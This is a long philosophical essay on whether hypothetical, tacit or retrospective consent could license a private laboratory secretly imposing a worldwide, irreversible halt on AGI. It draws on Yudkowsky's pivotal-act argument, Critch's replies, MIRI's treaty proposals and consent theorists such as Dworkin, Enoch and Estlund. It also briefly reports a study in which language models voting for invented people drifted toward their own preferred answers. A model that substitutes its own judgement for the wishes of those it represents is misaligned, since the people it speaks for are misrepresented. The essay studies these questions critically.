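# Hypothetical, tacit and retrospective consent to irreversible action against AGI

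## Consent and the case of stopping AGI without asking

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers believe that an AGI outside anyone's control could kill everyone, and that with so many companies and governments working towards one, somebody will eventually build it badly. A few of them have concluded that the first group able to do so may have to carry out what they call a pivotal act, a single action that changes the world enough to end the danger from uncontrolled AGI development for everybody. The rest of humanity would learn of it afterwards.

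People normally need permission before they do something large to someone else, and a group that stopped AGI without asking would have none. Hypothetical consent (people would have agreed if asked), tacit consent (they stayed silent) or retrospective consent (they approved afterwards) might substitute for that permission. Philosophers and lawyers have debated all three in medicine, government, revolution and war. Writers on AGI have hardly discussed them, so applying them to a pivotal act requires reasoning by analogy from those older cases.

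### The pivotal act and its critics

The best-known statement of the idea is "AGI Ruin", an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in June 2022. He argues that the first developer to reach AGI may be careful, but others will reach it soon after, and eventually weaker and less careful ones will too. If the careful developer does nothing with its AGI, it delays the danger by only a few months or years. To delay it longer, it has to use its AGI for something big enough to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example was burning all the world's GPUs, the processors on which companies train AI. He did not advocate this, but offered it as a rough measure of how much power the actual act would take. He also denied that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning one mild enough to be safe but still strong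 enough to work.

Two months before that essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) reported in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that he had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom meant it seriously. As Critch sets it out, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values, and if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Therefore the first group should shut the others down by force. Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because a company close to AGI will already have capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

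Critch's main objection is that intending to shut down rivals does harm long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory with such a plan must hire people willing to take an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. When staff leave and talk, rivals learn that the laboratory is prepared to violate their property boundaries, so they fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. Once the laboratory has a powerful technology, people inside it feel pressed to use it before competitors can stop them. Some readers who replied to the post accepted most of this but disputed the alternative. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that supporters of pivotal acts commit no fallacy but are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions.

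Critch answered "AGI Ruin" in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed that anything strong enough to stop all other AGI projects is unsafe, and for that reason argued that no single actor should attempt it. He thought humanity could still reach the same outcome through a process spread over many institutions, with states and companies each putting a different part in place. Critch thought this would be safer, because the change would come piece by piece, and more practicable, because no one would alarm others by preparing to change the whole world alone. He did not predict that it would succeed. Yudkowsky replied under the post, asking who would run such a system and what violence countries would face if they refused to let it monitor their computers. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are.

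The reply is partly right. Many institutions can coerce an unwilling country just as one can, and dividing up the work does not get the agreement of the people affected. But it does let each participant decline its part, so the process goes ahead only if those who carry it out actually agree. A pivotal act lacks even that check. Critch's argument from fear is also incomplete, because a laboratory that hid its intention perfectly would frighten nobody beforehand but would still override everyone else's boundaries when it acted.

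Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has since directed its public work at governments. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority because it had grown more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier development for a very long time. MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe on every path it considered except a coordinated halt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, and in December MIRI (2025) repeated that stopping the race would require international coordination. By June 2026, according to *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI had called in a newspaper for the US government to lead a global halt and was asking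 readers to lobby for one.

Under the draft treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Signatories would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of a threshold that about thirty models had passed by 2025, and would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. They could use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted military force against anyone still trying to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from within MIRI, admits that the treaty invokes force, but says this force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". That makes it materially different from a surprise, but the treaty would still not rest on everyone's agreement. Its first two parties hold about a fifth of the world's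 people, and a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, during which the others may ensure that it keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

Politicians and AI workers have moved some way in this direction. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain to ban such systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement by those workers asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), which presents MIRI's draft, concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If it never arrives, somebody with the means may again be tempted to act alone.

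### What consent does

In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign against superintelligence. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as complaining that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it." The complaint is valid only if people's agreement matters in itself, apart from how things turn out. If it does, a laboratory that halted AGI for everyone would have to answer the same complaint.

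Consent changes what one person may do to another. When a surgeon cuts open a patient's abdomen, it is treatment if the patient has agreed and a grave assault otherwise. The outcome does not change this, so operating on a competent patient who refused is wrong even if it cures them, and a patient who agreed to a careful operation has no complaint of assault if it fails.

Only valid consent has this effect. To give it, a person must be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the decision, which rules out small children and the unconscious. The person must also be informed about what will happen, the serious risks and the alternatives, and must agree without coercion. A patient who will die without surgery has little real choice but can still consent validly, because the surgeon did not cause the illness. Handing money to a robber under threat of death is not valid consent, because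 the robber created the danger. A laboratory that told the world "let us halt AGI or face extinction" would resemble the surgeon if it had stayed out of the race to build AGI, but would be more like the robber if its own work had helped to create the danger.

Consent also covers only a particular act by a particular person. A patient who agrees to have their appendix removed has not agreed to lose a kidney. Consent must come from whoever holds the right, or from someone that person has authorized. A majority that votes yes does not consent for the minority, unless the minority had already agreed to be bound by the vote.

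An act can be permissible without hypothetical, tacit or retrospective consent. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard survives by breaking into a locked cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker did nothing wrong, but still owes the owner for the furniture. A defender of the pivotal act can similarly argue that if the alternative is extinction, the reasons for acting are strong enough that nobody's permission is needed.

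A. John Simmons's "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999) separates two claims that defenders of the state tend to run together. A state is justified if having it is morally acceptable and better than any workable alternative without a state. It is legitimate if it has the right to impose duties on the particular people it governs and to make them comply. Simmons, who follows Locke, thinks that only those people's actual consent could give it that right, and that existing states mostly lack it. One can accept the distinction without accepting his view of consent. For example, an excellent plumbing firm is worth having, but its excellence does not give it the right to enter the house of someone who never hired it and then send a bill.

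Applied to single acts rather than states, the distinction is that an act is justified if there is good enough reason for it, while an actor is legitimate if it has the right to decide for those affected. Even if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes and stopping AGI is justified, the laboratory does not necessarily have the right to decide how long the stop lasts or who is exempt, and a government would not necessarily be wrong to try to undo it. Soares has proposed that whoever carries out such an act should hand the larger decisions back to humanity, which at least treats the right to decide as separate from the justification for the act.

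Critch relies on much the same distinction. He thinks humanity should have a way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning it. A reader objected to his describing regulatory efforts as "legitimate", because people use the word as a status club. Critch agreed and changed the text to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

### The halt example

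In a hypothetical case, a private laboratory reaches AGI before its rivals and keeps this secret. Its leaders are sincerely convinced that one of the rival projects will cause a catastrophe. Without asking anyone, they make further AGI development impossible anywhere on Earth for thirty years. AI systems already in use keep running. The act works as planned, and nobody can reverse it during that time. The example omits the method because it doesn't affect the argument.

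The halt causes disruption that kills several thousand people, and it leaves the world poorer for decades. Medicines that an AGI might have found come a generation late. A woman of forty with a slow, fatal illness may lose her best hope of a cure, while her newborn nephew may live to adulthood only because of the halt. Well-informed people disagree, both before and after the halt, about how great the danger was.

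The people affected did not actually consent in this case, because asking them would have defeated the plan. If the laboratory had announced it, rivals could have hidden their work or sped it up, and the laboratory's government could have seized the laboratory. So the people affected could not agree to a plan they did not know about. Consulting one friendly government in confidence would have helped little, since that government has no more authority over other countries than the laboratory has.

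Time is also short. Yudkowsky thinks the leader has months, perhaps a few years, before others catch up. MIRI's proposed route to a treaty begins with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Next come secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then do negotiations on binding limits begin. Completing all these steps would take more than a few months.

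Even with unlimited time to ask, the laboratory could not get everyone's consent. About a quarter of the world's eight billion people are under fifteen, and many of them are too young to consent validly to anything of this size. At the present rate of some 130 million births a year, nearly four billion more people will be born during the halt and will live under it, and nobody can ask them beforehand. Some adults would certainly refuse, including the owners of rival laboratories. It would be unfair to require unanimity of the laboratory alone, because no government has ever achieved it. But governments partly compensate with elections, courts and legislatures, through which people who lose a decision can contest it, and the laboratory has no such institutions.

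### Three substitutes

If actual consent given beforehand is out of reach, a defender of the halt can look for it elsewhere.

- Hypothetical consent is agreement that people never gave but would have given under stated conditions, for instance if they had known the risk and had time to think.
- Tacit consent is actual agreement that people express by silence or inaction, where everyone understands these to mean yes.
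- Retrospective consent, which philosophers also call subsequent consent, is agreement to an act that people give after someone has done it.

A claim of hypothetical consent is about a choice nobody faced, so no record of what people did can settle it directly. Tacit and retrospective consent require that people really agreed, so it makes sense to ask who agreed, when, and whether they could have refused.

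Hypothetical, tacit and retrospective consent are all different from a good outcome. Halting AGI might save every life on Earth even if every living person opposed it. That would be a strong reason for the halt, but it would not amount to anyone's consent. "They would have wanted it" is a different claim from "it was good for them", because people sometimes refuse what is good for them and are within their rights to do so.

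Gratitude is hard to distinguish from retrospective consent because the same person may both feel grateful and consent. Suppose a doctor gives a transfusion to a patient who had refused blood on religious grounds. The patient may be glad to be alive, and even thank the doctor, but still believe the doctor had no right to do it. People feel grateful for a benefit, but when they consent they give up a claim against the person who acted. Someone can therefore be thankful that AGI was stopped without giving up any claim against the laboratory that stopped it.

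Authorization in advance, finally, is actual permission from someone entitled to give it, so it needs no substitute. A legislature can pass an emergency law before the emergency, and the article on force in MIRI's draft treaty would give such permission between the states that signed it. The permission may be defective, or may not reach the people it is supposed to bind, but those who gave it can withdraw it before anyone acts on it. The laboratory in the halt example has no such permission from anyone.

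## Hypothetical consent and its moral force

A woman arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. She cannot consent to one, but most people think the doctor may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have said yes if awake. A defender of the halt can argue similarly that, although nobody asked humanity, people who understood the danger would have agreed.

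The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies this reasoning outside medicine, to a walker about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who does not share the walker's language holds them back by force. The walker is awake and objecting, which makes this case closer to the halt than the patient's. But the bystander needs to hold the walker only until an interpreter arrives and the walker can decide. Applied to AGI, the case supports a stop long enough to explain the danger and hear people's answer. A thirty-year halt that nobody can end sooner goes far beyond that.

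### A yes that nobody said

The classic objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). He was responding to John Rawls, who thought that real institutions should meet the principles of justice people would agree on if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all," not even a pale form of an actual one. Signing a bad contract gives someone a reason to keep to it, but the mere fact that they would have signed it does not.

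Dworkin imagines two poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. Before the game, the winning player would surely have accepted a rule that a hand is abandoned if the deck is short. According to Dworkin, this shows only that the rule is fair and sensible, which the first player could have pointed out directly. And perhaps the winner would have agreed only because they badly wanted to play, in which case they are lucky that nobody raised the matter.

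In his other example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This makes it harder to justify a thirty-year halt by hypothetical consent. Suppose a teacher would have agreed to the halt in its first week, when the danger looked greatest, but ten years later new research convinces her that people could now build AGI safely. What she would have said in the first week is no reason to hold her to the halt now, whereas an actual agreement to thirty years would at least be some reason.

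Dworkin made an exception for the transfusion. If the patient later condemns the doctor, perhaps after a religious conversion, it matters that he would have consented at the time. He was already inclined towards the decision when the doctor made it, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. Many people might be similarly inclined when the laboratory acts. The owners of rival laboratories would not be, and the woman of forty with a fatal illness may not be either.

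A defender might reply that these people would have agreed if they had not known their own situation. Several thousand deaths among eight billion people is a risk of less than one in a million for each person, and almost anyone would accept that to avoid a serious chance of extinction. Dworkin's answer to Rawls applies here too: selling a ticket on a longshot before the race may be in a gambler's interest, but that does not make it fair to take the ticket at that price when the horse is about to win. Similarly, the woman already knows that she is ill, and even if she would have agreed without knowing this, that does not make it fair to hold her to the agreement now.

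Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts much of Dworkin's objection but thinks hypothetical consent still has a use. A man who weeds someone's garden unasked cannot make the owner pay him $25 just because she would have agreed to that price. But Stark thinks that what suitably idealized people would agree to can show that a principle is justified, which gives real people a reason to follow it voluntarily. The right to force them to follow it must come from something else. She calls such principles "legitimate", though in Simmons's terms they are only justified. On her view, a defender could argue that everyone has reason to accept a rule against building AGI too early. The laboratory, however, makes AGI impossible for everyone, whether or not they accept such a rule, and hypothetical consent does not give it the right to do that.

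### Reasons that do all the work

There is a further doubt about whether the imagined yes contributes anything. The unconscious patient would have consented because she wants to live and cares about people and projects that she would lose. Those facts already seem reason enough to treat her. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument, which for her case runs as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
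2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does no work in making it permissible.

The second premise is hard to deny. We ask what someone would say if awake, informed or rational because people in those conditions respond better to reasons, so it would be odd if they agreed for no reason. The third premise may fail if "in virtue of" changes meaning partway through the argument. Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, gives the example of an unconscious mobster who wants to survive so that he can kill a witness. That wish would cause him to consent, but it is not a good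 reason for a doctor to save him. Enoch sees that the argument could be rejected this way but does not rely on it, because in politics the reasons for agreeing are usually meant to be good ones.

Instead he accepts everything up to the fourth step and denies that the fifth follows. He draws an analogy with chemistry. Different substances may dissolve in water because of different physical structures, but if they all affect an organism in the same way, the best explanation of the effect is that they are soluble. Likewise, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, love of life, blind trust in doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, and only because she would have agreed, then her hypothetical consent does matter. The reply works well for "if she had been awake" or "if he had known about the bridge", where we do not care why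 the person would agree. It works much less well for "if he had been rational", because applying that condition already involves deciding what good reasons there are.

Defenders of the halt are likely to claim that any rational person who understood the risk would have agreed to it. To test this claim, suppose that most people, fully informed, would still have refused out of fatalism or distrust of the laboratory. If the defenders would go ahead anyway, their justification doesn't depend on hypothetical consent. Their argument is then the same as that of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard, which doesn't depend on what the owner would have said.

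The philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between will-based and reason-based theories of consent helps to explain why these objections are hard to escape together. Consent matters in will-based theories because it shows that a person's will is engaged, and in reason-based theories because it shows that the person has reasons to accept the arrangement. Hypothetical consent shows only that a person's will would have been engaged, so a will-based defence of it faces Dworkin's objection, while a reason-based defence faces the Transitivity Argument. Enoch concludes that a successful defence must draw on what the particular person actually wants, whether or not they want it for good reasons.

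David Estlund, in *Normative Consent and Authority*, describes a case in which hypothetical consent has moral force. A saxophonist who also sings is in a coma. Surgeons can remove the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career as a saxophonist, or leave them and let a disease spread that would stop him singing. They should choose as he would, given his own beliefs and desires, even if something else would be better for him. Because he actually has those beliefs and desires, the answer has some connection to his will. That connection would largely disappear if the surgeons asked only what any rational person would choose. The surgeons can learn what one man believes and wants from his family, but a laboratory cannot do the same for eight billion people, so it will be tempted to ask what a rational person would accept. Even defining humanity's agreement is difficult.

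### Five patients

Enoch argues that replacing a real response with an ideal one is reasonable if the ideal one still serves the purpose for which we wanted the real one, and cheating otherwise. A thirsty person wants water to drink, so water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help. Defining red as what looks red to normal observers in good light may be acceptable, depending on why one wanted to tie colour to appearances. To apply this test to consent, we have to know why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. Enoch addresses this by considering five patients who all need the same transfusion.

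| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would gladly accept it | Permissible |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse from fear | Permissible |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses from fear | Unsure, but less troubling than treating the conscious Christian Scientist |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse for religious reasons | Unsure, but more troubling than treating the other unconscious patients |
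| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses for religious reasons | Unsure, but more troubling than treating the conscious anxious patient |

Treating the Christian Scientist seems worse than treating the anxious patient, but Enoch argues that hypothetical consent cannot explain why. Both would refuse if they were awake, and both might agree if they were rational, since we can suppose that a rational person would have neither the fear nor the faith. Enoch also denies that their later feelings explain the difference, because treating the Christian Scientist would still seem worse even if she were perfectly happy afterwards.

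Enoch's own explanation is that the two refusals differ in depth. The anxious man may wish he were not afraid, and may want his love of life to win. The Christian Scientist stands behind her refusal and wants to be someone who acts on it. Enoch borrows this idea of desires about one's own desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Treating the anxious man frustrates a desire he would rather not have, but treating the Christian Scientist assaults her self. The hypothetical consent that matters to Enoch is therefore what people would agree to if the desires they identify with prevailed.

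One might object that only the patient's deep commitments now matter, which makes consent irrelevant again. Enoch replies that the commitment counts because it is the patient's own, whatever its content, so a Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim. He also considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if awake, would have given in and asked for blood. Enoch is not sure what a doctor should do when this man is unconscious, but thinks his case differs from both a firm believer's and a non-believer's. If so, what the patient would have said matters as well as what he believes. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on an intuition that Enoch admits is unclear.

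Some objections to the halt would also run deeper than others. An investor who opposes it because his shares will fall, but wishes he put survival first, is like the man afraid of needles. A pacifist who believes that nobody may kill innocent people, even to save many more, is like the Christian Scientist. She can accept that the danger is real and that surviving would be good for her, and still reject a halt that kills several thousand people. More information about the danger would not change her mind, because her objection does not depend on its size. The woman of forty wants to live, and nothing suggests that she would rather not have that desire. She might give up her chance of a cure for her nephew's sake, but the laboratory has no right to assume that she would.

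So not everyone would have agreed, even with full information and time to reflect. Sorting objections into deep and superficial ones is also dangerous in practice. Enoch says we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. A laboratory would be an even worse judge of the commitments of people who oppose its own plan.

### Who has the last say

Enoch describes a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. He understands the risk and asks again. If she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy because the decision is his, even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments. He uses the example to separate two concerns behind asking for consent. Nonalienation is the concern that people's lives should fit the commitments they identify with, and sovereignty is the concern that certain decisions should be theirs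 to make.

Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern with nonalienation, because one person can treat another in line with that person's own commitments, but it cannot satisfy the concern with sovereignty. If the decision was mine and I said no, it makes no difference that I would have said yes in other circumstances. Sex is the clearest case, since no account of what someone would have wanted can make up for their refusal. Sovereignty matters much less with an unconscious patient because she cannot decide anything at the moment, which is why hypothetical consent seems to work so well in her case.

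Enoch thinks that in politics we care about both sovereignty and being ruled in line with our deep commitments, but he is especially confident about sovereignty. A dictatorship that ruled exactly in line with its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that accounts of legitimate political authority based on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". The halt, a thirty-year worldwide ban on a technology, is plainly a political decision, so his conclusion applies to it.

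Unlike the unconscious patient, most adults are awake and able to answer. The laboratory's defender might reply that humanity is in effect unconscious, because nobody can get its answer before a rival builds something dangerous. But the laboratory chose to keep its AGI secret, whereas the doctor did not cause the patient's silence. A doctor who sedated a patient to avoid hearing her refuse could hardly appeal to her unconsciousness. The need for secrecy may help to justify the halt, but it does not show that anyone agreed.

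Many people who would have voted for a halt might still resent a private company for imposing one. Enoch mentions a similar example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking.

Hypothetical consent still has some moral weight. Enoch thinks it can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, much as a boxer's consent may make a punch less wrong even if boxing is wrong. He also grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments counts in favour of a political arrangement. So a halt that nearly everyone would have endorsed is better, in this respect, than one that most people would have hated. Enoch does not claim that sovereignty always takes priority, since he is unsure whether a doctor must respect even the conscious Christian Scientist's refusal.

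### Refusals that do not count

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) makes a more radical proposal, which he calls normative consent. He starts from the conditions for valid consent, and notes that many theorists also hold that consent to slavery is void, however sincere. A refusal, by contrast, traditionally counts no matter how bad the reasons for it. Estlund asks why a refusal should not sometimes be void too, when it is wrong to refuse.

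Estlund imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. If refusing freed him from her authority, he would have escaped a duty by being despicable. Estlund therefore holds that the refusal is void and Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. On this view, Joe must obey even when she makes a modest mistake, such as sending him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund adds that Joe would have this duty even if nobody had asked him to agree, because he would have had it whichever answer he gave.

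The laboratory could use this idea to argue that refusing to let someone prevent extinction is wrong, so all such refusals are void and there was no need to ask. But Estlund limits the idea. He thinks a refusal of sex still counts even when it is wrong, and so does a selfish refusal to lend a car to a friend who has often lent you theirs. But a roommate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund has no general rule for telling such cases apart. He notes, though, that treating a refusal of sex or of the car as void would let someone interfere with another's person or property, while treating a refusal of authority as void only puts a person under a duty to obey and "does not permit anyone to do anything".

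If the laboratory had ordered its rivals to stop, Estlund's theory might have given them a duty to obey. But in the halt example the laboratory gives no orders and stops them by interfering with their work and property, so the car is the closer comparison. The stakes might change this. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund describes a neighbour who spitefully refuses to let you fetch your dog from his yard, and adds that people may die if you cannot reach it. Estlund leaves open whether the refusal still counts, and says his theory needs a better account of where to draw the line.

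A refusal must also be wrong to be void. In the plane example, everyone can see that the plane has crashed, and the flight attendant has training and a recognized position. In the halt example, well-informed people disagree about how great the danger is, and the laboratory competes with the companies it stops. Someone who refused because of reasonable doubts about the danger or the laboratory would do nothing wrong.

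The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2009 that normative consent is redundant, because whatever makes it wrong to refuse an authority could establish that authority directly. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection, since it asks what people ought to agree to and so is already about reasons. Estlund replies that a duty to consent can rest on deeper facts and still help explain the authority. That seems right as a point about explanation, but it does not help the laboratory much. To show that people had a duty to agree, the laboratory would first have to convince them that the danger justified the halt. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, rejects normative consent more broadly, because it lacks too many of the virtues of real consent to establish political obligation.

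Thomas Christiano, whom Hagemeier quotes, doubts that a void refusal amounts to consent. Someone who agrees to something deeply immoral has not refused it; their agreement just has no moral force. Likewise, someone whose refusal is void has not agreed to anything. A refusal ordinarily means that one should stop asking, but if it is void, one may ask again until the person consents. A void refusal would therefore give the laboratory at most permission to ask again, but its plan depends on never asking.

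## Defining what humanity would agree to about halting AGI

Whatever moral force hypothetical consent has, anyone who appeals to it must say who would have agreed to what, and under which conditions. Until then, "humanity would have agreed to the halt" is neither true nor false. Most living adults might accept a one-year stop if they believed that the danger was 50 percent. Far fewer would accept thirty years if they believed it was 1 percent. A defender of the halt has to settle five things:

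- who counts: living adults, everyone alive, future people, or every being that can feel
- what they know, including whose estimate of the danger they accept
- how much better they reason than real people do
- what they agree to: a halt, a halt of thirty years, or a halt that this particular laboratory imposes
- how their answers combine when they disagree

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret quotes a similar list from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who argued that the designers of AI systems that learn what people value cannot leave such choices to the AI. A laboratory that claims to know what humanity would want also has to make these choices.

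### Who counts

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, wherever their wishes agree. Arbital's later account of this idea (CEV), *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, counts everyone now alive, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because they cannot protest and partly because living people would take them into account if reflection led the living to care about them. A commenter replied that one could as easily count everyone who ever lived, count future generations, or give more weight to people with more influence, and that none of these options is the obvious choice.

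Moret objects to consulting only humans and leaving out animals and possible digital minds. He argues that nobody would accept consulting only men, or only the chief executive of an AI company, on the ground that they would probably care about everyone else after enough thought. He points to factory farming as evidence of how little people's concern for other species can be worth. If farmed animals' interests counted equally, even human survival might not easily outweigh them.

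Future people raise a different difficulty, because most of those born during the halt would never exist if a catastrophe came first. Counting all possible people therefore adds a huge group with a reason to want the halt, but we cannot list only the people who will actually exist without knowing whether the catastrophe would have happened.

### What they know and how well they reason

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. It seems fair to say that Fred would want box B, because he is mistaken about only one fact. In the halt example, the corresponding fact is whether a rival would have caused a catastrophe. Nearly everyone would accept the halt if they knew that it would have, and hardly anyone would if they knew that it wouldn't have. To say what people would agree to with full information, we therefore have to assume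 an answer to the question that well-informed people disagree about.

The alternative is to imagine people with the evidence available at the time. But if they accept the laboratory's estimate of the danger, their agreement is only as reliable as the estimate. A deliberative poll, as described in *DeliberationBench* (2026), is a fairer test. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Average opinions often shift substantially, so a defender of the halt must say whether humanity's answer is the one people give before deliberation or after it.

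Imagining what people would agree to if they reasoned better leaves even more room for error. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans. When the models predicted how each person would vote, 59 percent supported more immigration. When they judged what would serve each person's long-term interests, support rose to 92 percent. Across contested policies, this change moved the votes towards the answer the model gave when it was not representing anyone. Because the voters were invented, the experiment cannot show which answer was right for them. But a laboratory's leaders could easily shift their estimates towards their own views in the same way. They already believe that a halt is justified, so the more reflection they imagine for other people, the more agreement they are likely to find.

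### What they agree to and how their answers combine

People who would accept some halt to AGI may not accept a particular one. Suppose that 80 percent of people would accept some halt, that 60 percent of those would accept one lasting thirty years, and that half of that smaller group would let a private laboratory impose it. Then only 24 percent of people would agree to a thirty-year halt imposed by a private laboratory, even though the laboratory's leaders could truthfully report that 80 percent would accept a halt.

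Unanimity is out of reach, and there may be no option that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose a third of people prefer a thirty-year halt to a five-year one, and a five-year halt to none. Another third prefer five years, then no halt, then thirty years. The rest want no halt, but prefer thirty years to five because they think a short halt has drawbacks and makes no one safer. Different majorities then prefer thirty years to five, five years to none, and none to thirty, so whichever option the laboratory chose, most people would have preferred another.

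Giving more weight to stronger wishes may break such a deadlock, but it gives extremists more influence. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem in a scheme where everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. If 1 percent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, the others would have to give up almost anything to stop them.

### An earlier attempt: geoengineering

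Climate researchers had already faced the problem of worldwide consent. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. One country could do it alone, but it would change the weather for everybody. In "Toward Ethical Norms and Institutions for Climate Engineering Research" (2009), David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer borrowed from the ethics of medical experiments. Since nobody can ask eight billion people individually, as a doctor asks patients in a trial, they proposed that scientists obtain the global public's consent through its governments before any field experiment. They also proposed that no experiment last longer or reach further than its purpose requires.

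This proposal answers several of the five questions. Everyone alive counts, governments speak for them, and they agree to a particular experiment of limited size. The proposal still needs a rule for governments that refuse, and some governments do not represent their people. Pak-Hang Wong pointed out in "Consenting to Geoengineering" (2016) that writers who demand consent to geoengineering rarely explain what they mean by it, and he discussed explicit, implied and hypothetical consent separately. Morrow and his co-authors want explicit consent, though only from representatives. The laboratory in the halt example tells no government, so it would fail their test. A defender of the laboratory who appeals to hypothetical consent instead loses the main practical advantage of asking governments, which is that anyone can check whether the governments said yes.

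### Four definitions and their verdicts

Philosophers and economists have defined hypothetical agreement more exactly, but their definitions lead to different conclusions about the halt. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that AGI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone without the halt and none with it. Suppose also that an AGI that did not kill everyone would prevent 200 million of the roughly two billion deaths that would otherwise occur in those thirty years.

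The economist John Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. Suppose we count only deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Without the halt, this person has a 5 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe. With it, they have about a 2.5 percent chance of dying for lack of a treatment and less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the disruption. They would therefore choose the halt, but they would refuse it if the chance of dying in a catastrophe were only 1 percent.

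Rawls also imagined people who do not know who they are, but he did not let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they would choose the arrangement whose worst-off members do best. Some people die under either option, but a catastrophe kills everyone, so a chooser would accept the halt if they compared the options by their worst-off person, then by the next worst-off, and so on. They would accept it even if the danger were one in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities. Harsanyi objected that nobody who followed such a rule could fly to another city for a better job, since the plane might crash. But Rawls meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, not for single acts. He also thought that people would secure equal political liberties before anything else, and a private laboratory that decides for the whole world hardly respects those liberties.

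Under T. M. Scanlon's test, people know who they are, and an act is wrong if they could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that people must object on their own behalf, but with reasons that would hold for anyone in their position, and that the test compares these reasons one person at a time. Many small objections therefore cannot together outweigh a large one. Suppose the newborn nephew would otherwise live another eighty years, so that a 5 percent danger takes four years from him on average. If AGI would give his aunt, the woman of forty, a 30 percent chance of forty more years, the halt would make her lose about eleven years on average, after allowing for the same danger. Her objection is stronger than his until the danger reaches about 13 percent, however many newborns there are.

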